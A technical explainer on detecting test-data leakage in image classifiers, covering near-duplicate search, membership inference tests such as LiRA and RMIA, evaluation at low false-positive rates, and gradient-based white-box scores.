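# Detecting whether test data was in a model's training set from influence and gradient scores

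## What test-data leakage is and what a detector must decide

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its developers fit it to a set of labelled images, the training set, and then measure its accuracy on another, the test set. That accuracy is evidence of how well the classifier handles new images only if the test images are new to it. Test-data leakage means that the training set contains test images or near copies of them.

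An exact duplicate is an identical copy of an image. A near-duplicate comes from the same shot but has small differences in cropping, compression or colour. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, inspected suspicious pairs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two widely used collections of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and added a "very similar" category for different shots that a viewer can tell apart only at second glance. How similar two images must be to count as leakage is partly a matter of convention. Two neighbouring slices of one patient's brain scan are different images, but training on one makes the other easier to classify, and Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, count a shared patient as a separate form of leakage. Most detectors look only for the same picture.

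### How test images get into the training set

Leakage usually starts when dataset builders search the web for images by class name, download the results, and split the files at random into training and test sets. The search often returns the same photograph several times, at different sizes and for different queries, so a random split can easily put one copy in each set. Leis and Ma (2026), in *Scoring, Not Learning*, used a public archive of cheese photographs in which the same JPEG appeared under two filenames in one folder, and the same picture appeared at two resolutions under the names of two cheeses. When they shuffled the filenames and held out 15% for testing, 60.5% of the test images had a pixel-identical copy in the training set. Builders often remove exact duplicates before splitting, but Barz and Denzler point out that this misses copies with a shifted contrast or a different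 crop.

Other leaks are already present in public datasets when researchers download them. In one of the public brain-tumour collections that Vangala and colleagues audited, 88 of the 394 scans in the official test split are byte-for-byte identical to training scans. A larger collection was built partly from this one and contains about 83% of it. A researcher who trains on the larger collection and reports "external validation" on the smaller is therefore mostly reporting training accuracy.

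Test data can leak into a very large training set even when no dataset was split incorrectly. Developers scrape hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, and the photographs in the standard test sets came from the same websites. In *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025) call this inter-dataset leakage, to distinguish it from intra-dataset leakage between the splits of one dataset. They found some inter-dataset leakage for every benchmark they checked.

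### Why a copy raises the score

A large network can memorise a training picture, fitting its label without learning anything that applies to other pictures of the class. The network then labels a test copy of that picture correctly. Memorisation also helps it label near-duplicates, because training programs usually crop, flip and recolour each picture at random, and a near-duplicate may look just like one of those variants. On the filename split of the cheese archive, Leis and Ma's classifier scored 43.8% on the test images with a twin in training and 28.7% on the rest.

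That gap does not prove memorisation by itself, since the pictures that people copy most may be easier to classify. Comparing labels gives stronger evidence. Ramos and colleagues identified validation images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, that had a near-identical image in the training set. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, scored 80.4% on the whole validation set, 96.1% on the 812 images whose training counterpart had the same label, and 31.0% on the 868 whose counterpart had a different one. Ambiguous pictures are the most likely to get two different labels, so some of the drop is probably because these images are harder to classify, but a fall to 31% is consistent with a network that repeats the label it was trained on.

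A copy of a test image in the training set pulls the model's prediction towards the copy's training label, so it raises accuracy only where the test label agrees. Lobandi, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) show this in *E-Waste-Bench* with photographs of data-centre hardware. They kept the test images fixed and put near-duplicates of them back into the training set. Accuracy rose by 3.0 points against model-made labels but by less than 0.1 points against human labels, because a memorised copy reproduces the model-made label whether it is right or wrong. In the brain-tumour study, removing every copied image from the test set hardly changed the scores. A detector can therefore establish that an image leaked, but finding how much the leak raised the score takes a separate measurement.

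### One image, or a pair of images

Someone who suspects a leak can ask two different things, and they call for different tools.

To decide whether a model trained on a particular image, a detector needs a score for one example, meaning an image together with its label. An example is a member if it was in the model's training set and a non-member otherwise, and membership inference is the task of telling which from the trained model. The task comes from privacy research, where the worry is that a model might reveal whose medical record it trained on, so papers on it use the terms "attack" and "adversary". *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the task as a game. A challenger draws a training set from some distribution, trains a model on it, and flips a coin to choose between a training example and a fresh example from the same distribution.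 The tester receives the image, its true label and access to the model, and has to say whether the example was in the training set. Members and non-members come from the same distribution, so the example alone doesn't show which it is, and the evidence has to come from the model. Nearly every method computes a score $s(x,y)$ for image $x$ and label $y$, and answers "member" when $s(x,y)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The score and the threshold together make a detector.

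To find which training image is a copy of a given test image, the tester scores every training image against the test image and looks at the top of the ranking. One method compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes so that similar pictures get similar lists. This method doesn't use the model under test. *FineVision* (2025), a training collection for models that handle both images and text, was checked this way against 66 public test sets. The other method estimates influence, the change in the loss on one example when another example gains or loses weight in training. Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) reason in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* that a leaked copy should have more influence on its test image than any other training image. They grade methods by the top-$k$ detection rate, the share of test images whose copy is among the $k$ highest-scoring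 training images.

A pair score requires the training set, which outsiders seldom have, but a person can check its result by comparing the two images side by side. This check matters because similar images may not be copies. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 19.8% of the images in SLAKE, a medical question-answering benchmark, had an extremely close neighbour in a collection of figures from medical papers (4.2% with a different embedding network). Manual review of every flagged image found that the matching images showed the same kind of scan from the same angle, but of different patients.

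Membership scores can also miss leaks. If the training set holds a cropped version of a test photograph, the test photograph itself is strictly a non-member, so a perfect membership test would classify it as one even though the leak is real. Real scores partly avoid this problem because they don't separate exact members from near copies perfectly, and the arithmetic of training gives a reason to expect them to respond to near copies too.

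### Why training leaves a trace

The loss measures how wrong the model is on one example. Most classifiers use the cross-entropy loss,

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log f_\theta(x)_y ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, and $f_\theta(x)_y$ is the probability it gives to the true class. A probability of 0.5 means a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.99 means a loss of 0.01. The per-example gradient $g = \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x, y)$ is the vector of derivatives of this loss with respect to the weights. It has one entry per weight, so usually millions. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length, the gradient norm, is the steepness of that rise. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the current weights.

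Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, takes a small random batch $B$ of training examples and moves the weights against their gradients:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \sum_{(x,y)\in B} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

with a small step size $\eta$. Suppose the batch holds a single example with gradient $g$. To first order, its loss after the step is

$$\ell(\theta - \eta g) \approx \ell(\theta) - \eta\, \|g\|^2 ,$$

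so the step lowers the loss on the example it uses. The same step changes the loss on some other example, with gradient $g'$, by about $-\eta\, g \cdot g'$. For an unrelated picture that product may be small, or of either sign. For a near copy with the same label $g'$ is close to $g$, and its loss falls almost as much as if the step had used the copy itself.

Each pass through the training data includes steps to reduce the loss on every member, while the loss on a non-member falls only through what the model learns from other pictures. After many passes, members therefore have lower losses and smaller gradients on average. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) describes each round of training as pushing the gradient on a training record towards zero, which leaves "a distinguishable footprint". Detection is difficult because these differences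 hold only on average. A sharp, typical photograph of a frog can have a tiny loss and a tiny gradient in a model that never trained on it.

How much of the footprint a tester can measure depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's outputs. If those outputs are probabilities, the tester can usually calculate the loss too, because someone testing a benchmark usually knows the correct labels. With white-box access, the tester also has the weights and can compute every intermediate value. *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists per-example gradients, gradient norms and hidden-layer activations among the signals that white-box access adds.

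Many black-box methods also rely on reference models, which the tester trains with or without the example in question to learn what scores to expect. According to *ImpMIA* (Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues, 2025), such methods normally assume that the tester knows the training settings of the model under test, that the non-members resemble the training data, and that the tester knows what fraction of the candidate pool (the examples being searched) are members. An outside auditor may well know none of this.

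### Measuring how good a detector is

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that a detector flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of TPR and $1-\text{FPR}$, so guessing gives 50%.

Take 100 members and 100 non-members, and two invented detectors. Detector A scores 20 of the members above every non-member and puts everything else in random order. Detector B scores 20 of the non-members below every member and puts everything else in random order. At a strict and a loose threshold, one would expect roughly these counts:

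| Detector, threshold | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| A, loose | 60 | 50 | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| B, strict | 10 | 8 | 10% | 8% | 51% |
| B, loose | 100 | 80 | 100% | 80% | 60% |

The AUC is the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, so it summarizes all thresholds in one number. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, and 0.5 is chance. There are 10,000 member/non-member pairs here. Under A, the 20 top members score higher in all 2,000 of their pairs and the other 8,000 pairs split evenly, so the member scores higher in 6,000 pairs and the AUC is 0.6. Under B, the 20 bottom non-members score lower in all 2,000 of their pairs and the other 8,000 again split evenly, so the AUC is also 0.6. Yet A can be used to identify 20 members without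 a false alarm. B is good for ruling out images as members but nearly useless for proving a leak, because at an FPR of 1% it finds only about 1% of the members.

Some real tests behave much like Detector B. Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10 and tried the simplest membership test, which flags images with a low loss as members. Its balanced accuracy was 60%. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, the guess "member" was right only 48% of the time, while among the 1% with the highest loss, the guess "non-member" was always right. At an FPR of 0.1%, the test found no members at all. Golbari and colleagues compared a test based on the gradient norm with their own method, ImpMIA, on CIFAR-10. Both reached an AUC of 0.81, and both found few members at an FPR of 0.01%, but ImpMIA found 2.76% of them, about 25 times the 0.11% found by the gradient norm.

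A low false-positive rate (FPR) matters because leaked images are often a small minority. If 100 images in a test set of 10,000 leaked, an FPR of 1% produces 99 false positives, about as many as there are leaked images. For similar reasons, *LeakBoost* (2026), a membership test, uses TPR at low FPR as its main measure and AUC only as a supplement. A low FPR matters most when the tester wants to identify individual images, because a verdict on a whole test set can pool many weak scores.

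Pair scores face the same trade-off. Ramos and colleagues tested their embedding comparison on copies they had cropped, rotated, recoloured or otherwise altered, and got an AUC of 0.98. But at the threshold they chose for near-identical images, with an FPR of about two in ten million, the comparison detected only 16% of those copies. Leakage rates measured at such a strict threshold are best read as lower bounds.

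To set a threshold with a known FPR, the tester needs clean reference images that were certainly not in the training set, such as photos taken after training ended. These should otherwise resemble the test images, or the FPR measured on them may not hold for the test images. The table lists what a tester can do with each resource they may have.

| What the tester holds | Kind of detector it allows |
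|---|---|
| Outputs | Membership scores from the probabilities or the loss; with similar data and enough computing power, also reference models |
| Weights | Membership scores from the gradient norm or from self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss |
| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) | Gradient scores added up over the course of training |
| Training set | Pair scores by comparing images, without the model; together with weights or checkpoints, pair scores by influence |
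| Clean reference images | No score of their own, but a threshold with a known false-positive rate for a membership score |

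## Membership tests that use only the model's outputs

Gradient scores require the model's weights, so they are worth using only if they find members that output-only tests miss. The usual output-only baselines range from one that needs a single predicted label per image to one that needs hundreds of extra models.

### The gap test

The simplest test calls an example a member if the model classifies it correctly and a non-member otherwise. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analysed it, and Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, called it the gap attack, because its success depends only on the gap between two accuracies. Its TPR is the model's accuracy on training images, and its FPR is the accuracy on held-out images, which the model has not trained on. Averaging the TPR and $1-\text{FPR}$ gives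 the balanced accuracy:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{held-out accuracy}}{2}.$$

For a classifier with 100% training accuracy and 77% held-out accuracy, the test's accuracy is $0.5 + 0.23/2$, or 61.5%. The test flags all of the members and 77% of the non-members, so it beats chance only by ruling out the other 23% of non-members. It is close to useless for checking a benchmark, because it flags exactly the test images that the model gets right, and the share it flags is therefore the test score under suspicion.

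Yeom and colleagues proved that a large gap always means the model reveals some information about membership. A model with a small gap can also reveal it, because they built a training procedure that hides membership information in the model's answers to secret queries. Image networks trained this way lost very little accuracy.

A tester who sees only labels can still improve on the gap test by making more queries. Choquette-Choo and colleagues rotated or shifted each image, or searched for the smallest change that flips its predicted label, and flagged the images whose labels were hardest to change as likely training data. This worked as well as tests that use the model's probabilities, though the models were strongly overfitted and had small training sets.

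### The loss threshold

If the model returns probabilities, the tester can flag every image whose loss is below a threshold. Cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the true class, so this flags the images that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence. The tester trains no extra models and needs only some clean reference images to set the threshold.

The test fails at low FPRs, which matter most for detecting leaks. On the CIFAR-10 classifier described earlier, Carlini and colleagues report that it did no better than chance at any FPR below 20%. To see why, they trained 1,024 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and compared each image's loss in the models that had trained on it with its loss in the others. Images differed both in how high their loss was without training on them and in how much training on them lowered it. These two differences were separate,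 since some unusual images are easy to fit once the model trains on them, while some ordinary ones stay hard to fit even after training.

A single loss threshold misclassifies easy non-members as members, because their loss is also low. Only a high loss is informative. It suggests that an image is a non-member, because a network seldom keeps a high loss on an image after training on it many times. Carlini and colleagues also tried setting a separate threshold for each class and querying the model repeatedly with added noise, but neither helped at low false-positive rates.

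### LiRA: comparing an image with itself

The remedy is to learn what score each image gets with and without training on it. Carlini and colleagues do this in their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA:

1. Draw $N$ random training sets from data like that of the model under test, so that each image of interest is in half of them, and train a reference model on each set. For any one image, half of the models are then "IN" models, which trained on it, and half are "OUT" models, which did not. The same $N$ models serve for all the images.
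2. Take the probability $p$ that each reference model gives to the image's true class, and convert it to log-odds, $\phi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the IN values and another to the OUT values, which takes two means and two variances.
4. Compute $\phi$ for the model under test and divide its density under the first distribution by its density under the second:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}.$$

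5. Flag the image if $\Lambda$ exceeds the threshold.

Step 2 uses the log-odds because they roughly follow a normal distribution, whereas probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 and losses are badly skewed. Step 4 relies on the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which states that no test has a higher TPR at a given FPR than a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Strictly, the lemma would require the likelihood of the whole model. LiRA reduces the model to one number per image, so it is the best test only among those that use that number, and only if the normal distributions fit.

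In a hypothetical example, the model under test gives the correct label a probability of 98% for each of two pictures, so both have a loss of 0.02. Every standard deviation in this example is 1.

| Picture | Mean log-odds, OUT models | Mean log-odds, IN models | Log-odds, model under test | $\Lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a frog | 5 (99.3%) | 7 (99.9%) | 3.9 (98%) | 0.015 |
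| Frog half hidden by leaves | −1 (27%) | 4 (98.2%) | 3.9 (98%) | about 160,000 |

A loss threshold cannot separate the hidden frog from the clear one. LiRA classifies the hidden frog as a training example and the clear one as a non-member. It picks out the hidden frog because a model that had not trained on that image would almost never be so confident about it.

With 256 reference models, LiRA found 8.4% of the members on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100 at an FPR of 0.1%. Its balanced accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only slightly higher than the loss threshold's (63.8% versus 59.4%), so nearly all the benefit is at strict thresholds. Setting each image's threshold halfway between its mean IN and OUT losses found 1.7% of the CIFAR-10 members. Using log-odds and fitted distributions raised this to 5.6%, and also querying mirrored and shifted versions of each image, which the model may have seen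 in training, raised it to 8.4%.

Some members are much easier to detect than others. When Carlini and colleagues gave 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images random labels and added them to the training data, these images' IN and OUT scores were much further apart than those of typical images. LiRA should therefore be best at detecting leaked test images that are unusual or mislabelled, and worst at detecting ordinary ones. Missing ordinary images matters less for the benchmark score, since the model would probably have classified them correctly without the leak.

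An "offline" version takes less compute. It uses only OUT models, which the tester can train before knowing which images to check. It flags an image if the image's log-odds are improbably high for a model that was not trained on it. In the original experiments, it found 7.1% of the members, almost as many as the "online" version.

### RMIA: fewer models, more images

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, replace most of the reference models with ordinary images. Their test, RMIA, starts from the ratio $p_\theta(x)/\bar p(x)$, where $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model under test gives to the true class of image $x$, and $\bar p(x)$ is the average of that probability over the reference models. A ratio well above 1 means that the model is more confident about this image than such models usually are. To judge whether the excess is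 large, the tester computes the same ratio for many images $z$ from the general population that are not in the training set, and compares:

$$\text{LR}(x,z) = \frac{p_\theta(x)/\bar p(x)}{p_\theta(z)/\bar p(z)}.$$

The membership score of $x$ is the share of the images $z$ for which this value is at least $\gamma$, a constant set at 1 or a little higher. In the frog example, the OUT models average about 0.3 on the hidden frog, so its ratio is above 3, which is higher than the ratio of almost any $z$. The clear frog's ratio is just under 1.

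LiRA needs many models because it has to estimate how widely each image's scores vary, and a variance fitted to two or three values says little about how rare a score is. RMIA needs only an average from the reference models. The population images, which cost one query per model, supply the comparison. About 2,500 of them did nearly as well as 25,000. RMIA also has an offline version, which uses only OUT models and scales their average up to allow for the missing IN models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured these results on CIFAR-10:

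| Reference models | Test | AUC | TPR at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loss threshold | 0.58 | 0.01% |
| 1 | LiRA, offline | 0.53 | 0.48% |
| 1 | RMIA, offline | 0.69 | 1.19% |
| 4 | LiRA, online | 0.67 | 1.38% |
| 4 | RMIA, offline | 0.71 | 2.91% |
| 254 | LiRA, online | 0.72 | 3.39% |
| 254 | RMIA, online | 0.72 | 4.31% |

RMIA comes close to its best AUC with one reference model, though more models still raise the TPR at strict thresholds. In *PrivacyGuard*, Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025) at Meta found a smaller advantage for RMIA when they built it and LiRA into an auditing tool. On CIFAR-10, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.57 with three reference models. With seven, offline LiRA reached 0.53 and online LiRA reached 0.61.

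Researchers disagree about whether RMIA or LiRA is better when the tester has many models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that RMIA did better even with 254. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, cite later comparisons in which LiRA is at least as good with more than 128 models, and *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still treats LiRA as the main benchmark. They agree more about offline LiRA, which has repeatedly done worse than first reported. Zarifzadeh and colleagues got much weaker results from the original code, and Jebreel and Sánchez identified 3.3% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, or 4.5% when all images shared one variance.

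### LiRA under realistic assumptions

Overconfident models make LiRA look better than it is. Jebreel and Sánchez reproduced the original training recipe on CIFAR-10. The resulting classifier's average loss was 71 times as high on test images as on training images, which indicates more overfitting than its accuracies of 99.9% on training images and 93.6% on test images suggest.

To reduce overfitting, they then added rotations and colour changes, pasted patches of one picture into another, switched off a random 10% of units during training (dropout), and doubled the penalty on large weights. In a third version, they also started from a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it briefly. Neither set of changes reduced test accuracy.

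The second change concerned the threshold. Earlier evaluations usually chose it by looking at the scores of known members and non-members of the model under test, which an outside tester cannot do. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 256 models for each recipe and let each take a turn as the model under test. For each of the other models they found the threshold that would give the desired FPR, and they used the median of these. They also calculated precision, the share of flagged images that really are members, for candidate pools with few members. At a target FPR of 0.1%, online LiRA gave these averages:

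| Training | Test accuracy | Test loss ÷ training loss | TPR | Actual FPR | Precision, 10% members | Precision, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 93.6% | 71 | 10.2% | 0.10% | 92% | 51% |
| Against overfitting | 94.1% | 1.9 | 2.8% | 0.19% | 73% | 22% |
| Same, from a pretrained network | 97.0% | 1.4 | 0.6% | 0.11% | 37% | 5% |

Accuracy alone would not have predicted this drop. The gap test's formula gives a balanced accuracy of 53.2% for the first classifier and 52.3% for the second, yet LiRA's TPR dropped by almost three quarters. Across 41 training configurations, the ratio of test loss to training loss predicted LiRA's TPR much better than accuracy did. On traffic signs, where even the plain recipe gave a ratio of 1.4, LiRA found 0.27% of the members at an FPR of 0.1%, which is not far above chance.

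A stricter threshold does not make the verdicts fully reliable. At a target false positive rate (FPR) of 0.001%, the actual FPR for the models trained to limit overfitting averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. When 1% of the examples were members, precision averaged 67% for these models and 49% for those that started from a pretrained network.

Jebreel and Sánchez also repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment twelve times with different random seeds. At the strict threshold, LiRA detected 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all twelve. The ranking of images by the distance between their IN and OUT scores was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.83 between runs. This instability comes from retraining, so it doesn't undermine a membership decision about one fixed model, but a list of "detectable" images from one set of models poorly predicts which images will be detectable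 with another set.

Even these lower figures may overstate LiRA's performance. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, point out that researchers usually draw every training set from one fixed pool, often taking half of it each time, as Jebreel and Sánchez did. The sets overlap heavily, so the models' scores vary less than they would with fresh data. If all the variation came from the choice of data, drawing half the pool would halve the variance and increase the distance between the IN and OUT distributions, measured in standard deviations, by a factor of about 1.4. A test with a true AUC of 0.64 would then appear to have an AUC of 0.69.

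### What the tests cost and assume

The gap test and the loss threshold require no training. RMIA is useful with one to four reference models. LiRA works best with 64 or more, and with fewer it helps to use a single variance for all images. On Jebreel and Sánchez's equipment, one CIFAR-10 classifier took about 7 minutes to train and 256 took about 29 hours. A comparable reference model takes about as much computing to train as the model under test, so if that model took a month, most outside testers could not train even one. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) describes a newer method that trains the reference models partly to imitate the model under test, but training is still its most computationally demanding step.

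Reference models also have to resemble the model under test, though some mismatches do little harm. Carlini and colleagues tried LiRA on publicly available classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, with the official test images as non-members, which is close to a real audit. Against a ResNet-34, using smaller or larger networks of the same family as reference models lowered the TPR only from 5% to 4%, at an FPR of 0.1%. In their other experiments, correctly guessing the random crops and flips used in training mattered most, while the choice of optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) hardly mattered.

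The reference data should come from the same kind of source as the real training set, but need not overlap with it. LiRA's true positive rate fell when the model under test was trained on CIFAR-10 and the reference models were trained on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. Zarifzadeh and colleagues found that a similar shift affected every test they tried, though RMIA still had the highest AUC.

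A tester looking for leaked test images also needs to check the reference data for near-duplicates of those images. If one goes unnoticed, some of the OUT models will have trained on it. Their scores then move towards those of the IN models, and LiRA can miss a real leak. This is a serious risk when the tester collects reference images from the same websites as the developers did.

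## The size of an example's gradient as a sign of membership

With white-box access, the simplest gradient test flags an image as a member if its gradient norm is below a threshold. This can improve on thresholding the loss only if the norm depends on something besides the loss.

### Why members tend to have small gradients

Strictly, training only has to bring the sum of the gradients over the training set to zero, so the gradients on individual members can stay large as long as they cancel. Suppose a model with a single weight $c$ is fitted to the values 0 and 2 by minimizing the squared error. The best choice is $c = 1$, where the gradients on the two examples are 2 and −2, which sum to zero even though neither is small.

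A large network can avoid such compromises because it has enough weights to fit almost every training image separately. Once it gives an image's true class a probability close to 1, changing the weights can barely lower the loss on that image any further, so the image's gradient is close to zero without being cancelled by the gradients of other images. Nasr and colleagues also expect gradients on members and non-members to differ even where the network's predictions generalise well, because a gradient has millions of entries and the training set often has only a tenth as many examples.

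How closely a network fits its members varies a lot. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, compared the average confidence of several networks on images they classified correctly. A DenseNet (a type of convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100 averaged 99.96% on training images and 94.67% on test images. InceptionV3, a public ImageNet classifier, averaged 84.0% and 81.9%. Many of InceptionV3's training images must still have sizeable gradients, so a test based on gradient size would probably do badly on it.

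### What the norm adds to the loss

The last layer of a classifier takes a list of features $h$, which the earlier layers have computed from the image, and multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$ to get one score per class, $z = Wh$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Write the label as a vector $y$ with a 1 for the true class $c$ and 0 elsewhere (a one-hot label). The cross-entropy loss is then

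$$\ell = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log \sum_j e^{z_j},$$

and its derivative with respect to the score $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$. Since $z_k = \sum_i W_{ki} h_i$, the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{ki}$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,h_i$. In matrix form,

$$\nabla_W\, \ell = (p - y)\,h^\top, \qquad \|\nabla_W\, \ell\| = \|p - y\|\,\|h\|.$$

The norm is the size of the prediction error times the size of the features. Take three classes, the first of them correct, and $\|h\| = 10$:

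| Probabilities | Loss | $\lVert p-y\rVert$ | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0245 | 0.245 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.510 | 5.10 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.490 | 4.90 |

The confident prediction has a much smaller loss and gradient norm than the other two. Those two have the same loss, but their norms differ by only 4% because the network spreads the remaining 40% of the probability differently over the wrong classes.

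That difference can never be large. Let $q = 1 - p_c$ be the total probability the network gives to wrong classes. For a given $q$, $\|p-y\|$ is smallest when the network spreads $q$ evenly over the wrong classes, and largest, at $\sqrt{2}\,q$, when one wrong class gets all of it. The largest value is 15% above the smallest with three classes, and about 41% above it with very many. Since the loss determines $q$, it determines $\|p-y\|$ to within 41%. The feature norm $\|h\|$ can vary more, but a picture may have a large feature norm whether or not the network trained on it. The last layer's gradient norm therefore gives mostly the same information as the loss, with a little more from these two sources of variation.

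The earlier layers follow the same pattern. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights $\theta_l$ of any layer $l$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_l}\, \ell = J_l^\top (p - y),$$

where $J_l$ is the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to those weights. The gradient with respect to the image's pixels has the same form, with a matrix $J_x$ of derivatives with respect to the pixels. All of these gradients shrink to zero as $p$ approaches $y$. A gradient test can therefore beat every test that uses only $p$ and $y$ for the image in question only if $h$ or the matrices $J$ differ between members and non-members with the same probabilities. The algebra leaves open whether they do.

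### Norms as membership scores

Rezaei and Liu tested what gradient norms add in practice by computing the gradient of the loss on an image, first with respect to the weights and separately with respect to the pixels. A large weight gradient means the network would need to change a lot to fit the image. A large pixel gradient means a slightly altered image would get a much more confident prediction. Both gradients have far too many entries to use directly, so they reduced each to seven numbers, including the sum of absolute values, the ordinary norm, the largest entry, and the skewness and kurtosis (how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the entries are). A logistic regression then used the seven numbers to predict whether the image was in the training set.

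They gave the tester generous help, revealing the membership of up to 80% of the images and asking only about the rest. For comparison, they trained classifiers on the probabilities alone. The table gives balanced accuracy and FPR for the images that each network classified correctly, which include most of the members:

| Network and dataset | Probabilities | Weight gradient | Pixel gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
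| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.5%, FPR 92% | 51.9%, FPR 41% | 51.8%, FPR 39% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.8%, FPR 92% | 52.8%, FPR 22% | 49.9%, FPR 36% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 54.0%, FPR 81% | 54.9%, FPR 16% | 54.4%, FPR 13% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 55.1%, FPR 83% | 57.7%, FPR 31% | 56.7%, FPR 31% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 54.0%, FPR 84% | 53.0%, FPR 38% | 54.3%, FPR 30% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.6%, FPR 77% | 69.7%, FPR 8% | 70.2%, FPR 6% |
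| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 50.0%, FPR 45% | 49.3%, FPR 43% | 52.1%, FPR 49% |

In most rows, accuracy improves by a percentage point or two, well within the standard deviations that Rezaei and Liu report. The false-positive rates fall much further, but part of that drop comes from a change of threshold. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, the reported figures imply that the attack using the weight gradient flagged 26% of members and 16% of non-members, while the attack using the probabilities flagged 89% and 81%. A stricter threshold on the probabilities would also have flagged fewer non-members, and without the full ROC curves we can't tell which score is better at the same false-positive rate.

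The CIFAR-100 DenseNet is an exception. The weight gradient identified about 47% of its members at an FPR of 8%. This network also has the widest gap in confidence between training and test images, so according to the algebra it should have the largest difference in norms. Even so, with 100 leaked images in a test set of 10,000, the test would find about 47 of them and raise about 800 false alarms. Golbari and colleagues' comparison showed the same weakness.

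Rezaei and Liu also used the pixel gradient to measure how far an image is from the decision boundary. They moved the image along the gradient until the predicted label changed, and recorded the distance. On correctly classified images, this gave a balanced accuracy of 49% to 53%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues had more success with such distances, but on strongly overfitted models.

### Classifiers trained on the whole gradient

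A norm throws away the direction of the gradient, and with it most of what the matrices $J$ could reveal. Nasr and colleagues instead trained a neural network to recognise members from the full gradient. For each image, its inputs are:

- the gradient for each layer's weights
- the activations (outputs) of each layer
- the final probabilities, the loss and the one-hot label

Each input goes through its own small network, which is convolutional for the gradients and fully connected for the other inputs. Another network combines their outputs into a single score.

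A tester who knows some of the members can train the whole system on known members and non-members, so that the score is a probability of membership. When no members are known, Nasr and colleagues train the system to compress its inputs into one number from which a second network can reconstruct features such as the gradient norm. They then sort the images into two clusters by that number.

Nasr and colleagues ran the attack on publicly available networks that other people had trained. On a CIFAR-100 DenseNet with 82% test accuracy, an output-only attack was right 54.5% of the time and the white-box attack 74.3%. The gain came from the gradients, as using the activations of every layer was no better than using the output. They attribute this to early layers extracting simple features that are not specific to the training images, and to the output already containing most of what the last layers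 reveal about membership.

The gain of 20 points depends on a weak baseline, however. Rezaei and Liu used the same collection of published networks and report that the DenseNet was 99.98% accurate on training images and 82.83% accurate on test images. With those accuracies, the gap test alone would be right 58.6% of the time, more often than the output-only attack. In *Stolen Memories*, their 2020 paper on white-box membership inference, Leino and Fredrikson judged attacks by how far they exceeded this gap test. Rezaei and Liu's own classifier, which used only the probabilities, reached 66.7% on this network. The white-box attack beats that by about 8 points, which is still better than most results for norms alone.

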